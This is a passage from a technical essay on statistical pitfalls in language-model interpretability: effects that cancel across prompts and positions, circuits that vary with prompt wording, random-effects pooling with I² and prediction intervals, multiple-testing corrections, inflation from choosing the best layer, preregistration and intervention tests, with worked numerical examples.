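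The copying task also gives scores less opportunity to cancel across positions. Its two prompts differ only in the last five tokens, so all earlier positions have scores of exactly zero, and 64% to 74% of the attribution was at the final token. In the indirect-object prompts, the first changed name comes near the beginning, and it can affect every later position. The copying study also used one score per edge and position for a whole set of prompts, so effects with opposite signs in different prompts had probably cancelled before the researchers measured how much was lost by summing over positions.

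A different list of edges doesn't necessarily mean a worse circuit, either. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, using words of different frequencies and repeating each extraction three times with new data. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency range. But circuits did about as well on one another's test data as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. The tests of position-aware circuits are therefore stronger evidence against summing than the 17% changes in the selection.

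### Cancellation across prompts

An edge or component can also raise M on some prompts and lower it on others. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measured this for individual components with

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / (sum of absolute effects).

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For effects of 3, −2, 2 and −1 on four prompts, it is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. They found that effects often cancelled across indirect-object prompts in Pythia models of several sizes, but did not test how many important components an ordinary average would miss.

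To avoid such misses, they take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging. Noise then inflates the scores of components with no effect, but this matters less here because the estimates are only a first filter. They test the highest-ranked components by actually replacing their activations, which exposes false alarms. But a component ranked far down the list may never be tested.

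However, their formal definition of a component's true contribution takes the absolute value after averaging. A test based on that definition would discard a component whose effects on different prompts cancel out, even if it affects every prompt.

Kramár and colleagues also found that effects can cancel within a single prompt, because a component affects the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the indirect effect is estimated as −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

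The remedy is to block the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This requires an extra backward pass for each layer. Of the three missed components whose estimates improved most clearly, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause.

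### Does one circuit describe every prompt?

An accurate average over prompts can still describe few of them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exact effects for every edge of GPT-2 small on individual indirect-object prompts and found the effects varied widely between prompts. The variation therefore doesn't come only from the approximation in attribution patching.

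They describe a circuit as a statistical estimate, made by averaging each edge's effects over a sample of prompts and then applying a selection rule. The rule can magnify small differences. If the cutoff is 1.00, an edge that averages 1.02 is kept and one that averages 0.98 is dropped, but a slightly different sample could reverse the result.

Researchers often check an averaged circuit by how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour on each prompt, but a poor score on some prompts is weak evidence that averaging has failed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use the measure

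unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's change in M) / (full model's change in M)|,

where each change is the difference in M between the two prompts. If the full model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the gap is only 0.20. If the changes are 0.80 and 0.40, the gap is twice as large but unfaithfulness is only 0.5. Wu and colleagues found values as high as 20 even when they built a separate circuit for each prompt, mostly where the full model's change was close to zero. They conclude that this variation is largely harmless.

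A more serious problem is that the circuit depends on the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues built a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The promp

ts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no overlap between groups. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can express the task in countless ways.

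In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which needs only one forward pass, to trace a circuit for each indirect-object prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters according to whether the answer was the first or second name in the prompt. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which followed the prompts' wording instead. An analyst who balanced the prompts for name order would therefore have controlled for the main source of variation in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia-160M.

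A component that appears in both clusters may work differently in each. One attention head in GPT-2 small copies the correct name to the output in both cases, but the signals that determine where it attends had a negative cosine similarity between the two clusters, so averaging them would cancel part of each. When the answer was the second name, the head relied on a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as marking the second item in a pair. It used more general cues about sentence structure when the answer was the first name. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive.

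Bayat Makou and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the overlap figures, since their circuits also looked different but were largely interchangeable. Their experiment doesn't settle the question, because it varied word frequency and kept the prompt's structure fixed. Their test can detect real differences. They trained small models to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table, depending on the first token. The parts of a circuit specific to one method didn't help with the other.

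They point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one group of prompts work on another. In one relevant case, Wu and colleagues tried to use a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. A single failure can't show how common the problem is. Testing each template's circuit on all the others would show whether the model uses different mechanisms or the search merely selects different edges.

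## How can an analyst tell whether an average can be relied on?

Testing circuits on one another's templates requires a new experiment. An analyst can check any average more quickly by looking at the individual effects already measured to compute it.

Suppose an analyst measures a model's gender gap with ten templates and fills each one with many names. Five templates give an effect of 0.6 and the other five give −0.5, so the mean is 0.05. Because the number of names is limited, each template's effect has a standard error of 0.1.

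### Checks that need no new data

The analyst should plot the effects before averaging them. Here the plot would show one cluster at 0.6 and another at −0.5, with nothing near the mean.

The analyst should next compare the signed mean, 0.05, with the mean of the absolute values, 0.55. These would be the same size if all the effects had the same sign, so the gap shows that positive and negative effects have cancelled. It doesn't show how many templates have effects of each sign, because nine templates at 0.33 and one at −2.5 would give the same two means. The analyst should therefore also report the share of templates whose effects have the opposite sign to the mean, which is 50% for the original data and 10% for this alternative.

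Noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 in every template but each measurement has a standard error of 0.6. The measured effects would then average about 0.48 in absolute value, and about 47% of them would be negative. With a standard error of 0.1, every effect in the earlier example is at least five standard errors from zero, so the signs are almost certainly real.

### Splitting by known causes

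If effects disagree, the analyst should look for a reason. Text length, negation, answer format and the number of tokens per word can all change a result, so they are good candidates. Suppose the five positive templates are multiple-choice questions and the five negative ones ask for free text. Two separate averages, 0.6 and −0.5, then describe the data exactly. (When two tasks differ in their mix of cases, the analyst can compare them within each kind of case and give both the same weights.)

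An explanation found this way may be a coincidence. If an unrelated property divides ten templates into two groups of five, it has a 2 in 252 (0.8%) chance of matching the signs perfectly. An analyst who tries 20 such properties has a 15% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The analyst can reduce this risk by listing the likely causes beforehand or by testing the explanation on new templates.

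The most convincing test changes only the suspected cause. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, trained probes on four Polish models to distinguish famous athletes, cities, writers and musicians from invented ones. Probes trained on one category usually worked on the others, and the only large drops involved cities. The prompts asked "who is" about people and "what is" about cities. When Brzezinka used the same neutral question, "What do you know about", for cities and writers, probes transferred to cities with an AUROC of at least 0.999. The wording had caused those drops, although probes trained on cities still did somewhat worse on other categories.

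### Repeating the analysis with another pooling rule

A result that holds under two reasonable pooling rules is less likely to depend on the choice of tokens. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) ranked English, Hausa and Yoruba by how reliable their concept directions were. With the final token, English came first and Yoruba last in all 77 comparisons that had results for every language. With mean pooling, this order held in 56 of 65, so the ranking is fairly robust to the choice of pooling rule.

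Mean pooling also created a problem that a reliability score alone would not have revealed. For one model in Yoruba, the most reliable layer had an agreement score of 0.943, but the direction was probably reliable because it measured text length. Its overlap with length was 0.997, above the study's limit of 0.15.

The same check applies to other processing choices. Brzezinka clipped the largest 1% of activations before measuring how evenly a layer's activity was spread over its neurons. In the smallest model, this measure distinguished famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 22. When the largest 5% were clipped instead, the AUROC at layer 22 fell to 0.51, which is close to chance, but another layer still reached 0.91. These results are therefore strong evidence that the model distinguishes the names but weak evidence that layer 22 is special.

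### What a random-effects analysis adds

A random-effects analysis separates real differences between templates from noise. It treats each measured effect as the true effect for that template plus sampling error, and assumes that the true effects vary around a mean with variance τ². (Guo and Caliskan used this model to combine bias scores.)

The calculation starts with

Q = Σ (dᵢ − mean)² / sᵢ²,

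where dᵢ is the measured effect for template i and sᵢ is its standard error. The mean gives more weight to precise measurements, but here all the standard errors are equal. If all K templates had the same true effect, Q would be about K − 1. In the example, K − 1 is 9 and Q is 302.5. The I² statistic converts this into a share,

I² = 1 − (K − 1)/Q,

with negative values set to zero. I² is 97%, meaning that nearly all the variation between the measured effects reflects real differences. With equal standard errors, the usual estimate of τ² is the sample variance of the effects minus the sampling variance, or 0.336 − 0.010 = 0.326.

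The analyst can then calculate two intervals. A 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the mean, and a 95% prediction interval describes where the true effect in a new, similar template is likely to be. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, use

prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the mean and t comes from a t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom (2.26 for ten templates). The confidence interval leaves out τ² under the square root. This table compares the example with ten templates that agree:

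| | Opposed templates | Agreeing templates |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Five at 0.6, five at −0.5 | Five at 0.7, five at 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Share with a negative effect | 50% | 0% |
| I² | 97% | 10% |
| Standard deviation between templates, τ | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | −0.36 to 0.46 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new template | −1.31 to 1.41 | 0.49 to 0.71 |

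Adding templates makes the estimate of the mean more precise but doesn't reduce how much the effect varies between templates. With 500 templates at 0.6 and 500 at −0.5, the confidence interval would shrink to between 0.02 and 0.08, but the prediction interval would still run from −1.01 to 1.11. The analyst could report a significant positive average effect even though half the templates had a large negative one.

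I² doesn't show whether effects differ in sign. Adding 0.8 to all ten opposed effects would make them all positive and leave I² at 97%. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, therefore report I² together with a direction split, the numbers of positive and negative effects. They studied 64,380 attempts to fix software problems, made by AI agents in 126 configurations. Each configuration combined a language model with a framework that supplies its tools. For each configuration with enough data, they measured how features of an attempt were related to its success.

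| Feature | Lower value went with success | Higher value went with success | Pooled effect | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 47 configurations | 48 configurations | 0.006 | 69% |
| Number of turns | 111 configurations | 4 configurations | 0.320 | 91% |

The number of turns has the higher I², but its effect has the same direction in almost all configurations and varies mainly in size. For the error rate, the pooled effect is only 0.006 because positive and negative associations largely cancel. The I² of 69% shows that much of the variation is real, which the 47–48 split alone could not show because noise around zero would also split about evenly.

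Ma and colleagues also measured how much of the real variation between configurations the framework explained. It explained 64% for the number of turns and 36% for the error rate. The 36% isn't evidence of a link, because with 43 frameworks, even randomly shuffled labels explained 33% on average.

### The limits of a prediction interval

The usual prediction interval assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, which is clearly wrong for the opposed templates. Siemens and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of new cases expected to fall above or below chosen thresholds. For example, exercise programmes for heart patients improved quality of life on average, and the method predicted a relevant benefit in 65% of comparable studies and relevant harm in 3%. For the opposed templates, with thresholds of 0.3 and −0.3, it predicts that 34% of new templates will fall above the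 upper threshold, 29% below the lower one and 37% in between. None of the ten templates falls in between, so the analyst still needs the plot.

The interval is also unreliable when there are few contexts. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of analyses in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. The average share of true effects that the intervals covered hardly changed when those effects formed two clusters, but it changed a lot when there were few studies. In one setting with seven studies, most methods produced 95% intervals that covered only 80–90% of the true effects on average. A more complex method, based on repeated simulation, averaged close to 95%, but about half of its intervals covered 99% or more, and a few that covered far less brought the average down. With ten templates, the interval is better read as a warning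 that effects may differ than as a precise forecast.

An I² of zero doesn't prove that the templates agree, either. If the ten opposed effects had standard errors of 0.6, Q would be 8.4 and I² would be zero, because the data would be too noisy to show whether the templates differ.

### The cost of not averaging

Analysing every combination of layer, pooling rule and template separately can produce many false positives. With 32 layers, 3 pooling rules and 10 templates, there are 960 analyses, and about 48 would pass a 5% significance test by chance if no effect existed. These might look convincing, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and tend to pass together.

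*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a BERT model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The researchers averaged the model's activations over tokens for 300 sentences from film reviews, then tested many directions in every layer for a correlation with sentiment. Several correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

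A correction for multiple tests would remove these results. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 960 analyses would need a p-value below 0.00005. The Holm correction is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a test fails. Sadeghi and Becker applied the Holm correction to all 18 of their comparisons between pooling rules, including those they left out of their results table. Counting only the comparisons in the table would have made the correction too lenient.

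A correction can't show whether the model computed a property or whether the property was already available from the words. To test this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares the trained model with copies that have random weights. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of a trained BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. The trained model still contains information about sentiment, but much of it is available from the words themselves and survives random processing, so the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the layers computed it.

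### Accounting for the choice of layer

Reporting only the best layer is also a form of multiple testing. If 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.70 and each measurement has independent noise of 0.03, the best layer will score about 0.76 on average. The real inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring layers are correlated, and the analyst can measure it with a permutation test.

Vicidomini did this for a truth direction in July 2026. The study used 45 pairs of true and false statements and the 29 sets of activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels "true" and "false" within pairs, repeated the whole analysis including the search for the best layer, and recorded the highest AUROC. Over 200 repetitions, this chance score averaged 0.588, not 0.5, and exceeded 0.664 only 5% of the time. The real score was 0.938. None of the 200 chance scores reached it, so the p-value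 was

(1 + 0) / (200 + 1) ≈ 0.005.

The direction clearly passes, but an AUROC of 0.63 from the same analysis would have been unremarkable, although it looks well above 0.5.

The chance level depends on the data and on how many choices the analyst makes. Brzezinka's chance scores averaged about 0.65 for 84 names, and the threshold for significance was 0.70 to 0.74. Chance scores were above 0.5 partly because an AUROC of 0.4 was counted as 0.6, on the grounds that a reversed score separates the groups equally well. Under that rule, no chance result can fall below 0.5.

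Another solution is to choose the layer on one set of data and measure its performance on another. Bajwa and Poesio chose their detection layer by cross-validation on the training data, repeatedly fitting a probe on four-fifths of the examples and testing it on the rest. They kept matched pairs together, because separating them would let the probe learn about a test example from its partner. With the ten templates, the analyst should likewise hold out whole templates rather than random sentences from each.

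Choosing a layer on test data can inflate its score, by an amount that varies widely between studies. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing the layer on separate data lowered accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also found little inflation when it checked its probes' settings. But in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, a middle layer appeared to beat the final one only because of that choice. Inflation should be largest when test sets are small and layers have similar true scores, so low inflation in one study is weak evidence that another can skip checking for it.

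### Fixing choices in advance

Analysts can avoid much of this selection by writing down their choices before seeing the results. The plan would name the ten templates, the eligible tokens, the pooling rule, the layer or the method for choosing it, the expected direction of the effect and the result that would count as a failure.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, is a good example to follow. Before computing any result on a model's held-out data, the researchers recorded the data split, the layers, the method for finding a direction and six predictions in a version-control system, which logs every change. They gave each prediction a numerical pass mark, tested it only once and reported the failures as well.

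Planning the analysis in advance makes an unexpected result easier to believe. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of a model's internal features and found the opposite. The researchers had fixed the analysis beforehand, so they couldn't have chosen it to produce that result.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers who plan their analyses can still explore, provided that readers can see which analyses came from exploration. A planned choice can still be wrong. For example, someone who commits to mean pooling in advance will miss a 20-token threat in a long document.

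### Testing a representation by intervention

A significant score on held-out data shows that an analyst can read a property from the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, the analyst can change the activation along the proposed direction and measure how the output changes. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* measures the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the opposite sign, and how an intervention changes this difference. The analyst should compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length, and report both the average effect and the share of inputs for which the output moves the wrong way.

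The conclusions an intervention can support depend on which outcome is measured. Vicidomini found that feed-forward blocks just after the best layer made truth harder to read from the activations. Removing the part of their output that lay along the truth direction restored readability in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction changed nothing. This is good evidence that the blocks weaken the signal along that direction. But the intervention was again judged by how well truth could be read from activations, so it doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the direction.

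An intervention that doesn't change the output can also mislead, because another component may do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Deleting A never changes the output, because B still supplies the answer. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Replacing an activation with one from a contrasting prompt can therefore reveal an influence that deletion misses.

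### When a plain mean is enough

A plain mean is enough when the effects agree closely. For the ten agreeing templates, the prediction interval runs from 0.49 to 0.71, so the mean of 0.60 describes every template well. Analyzing each template separately would add little information and increase the risk of false positives.

An average can also be enough when effects disagree, if only the total matters and the mix of cases stays the same. If a company uses only the ten opposed templates, and uses them equally often, the mean of 0.05 is more precise than it appears in the table, because the only uncertainty comes from the names. The standard error falls from 0.18 to 0.03, which gives a confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.11. This interval doesn't predict the effect of any template the company adds later.
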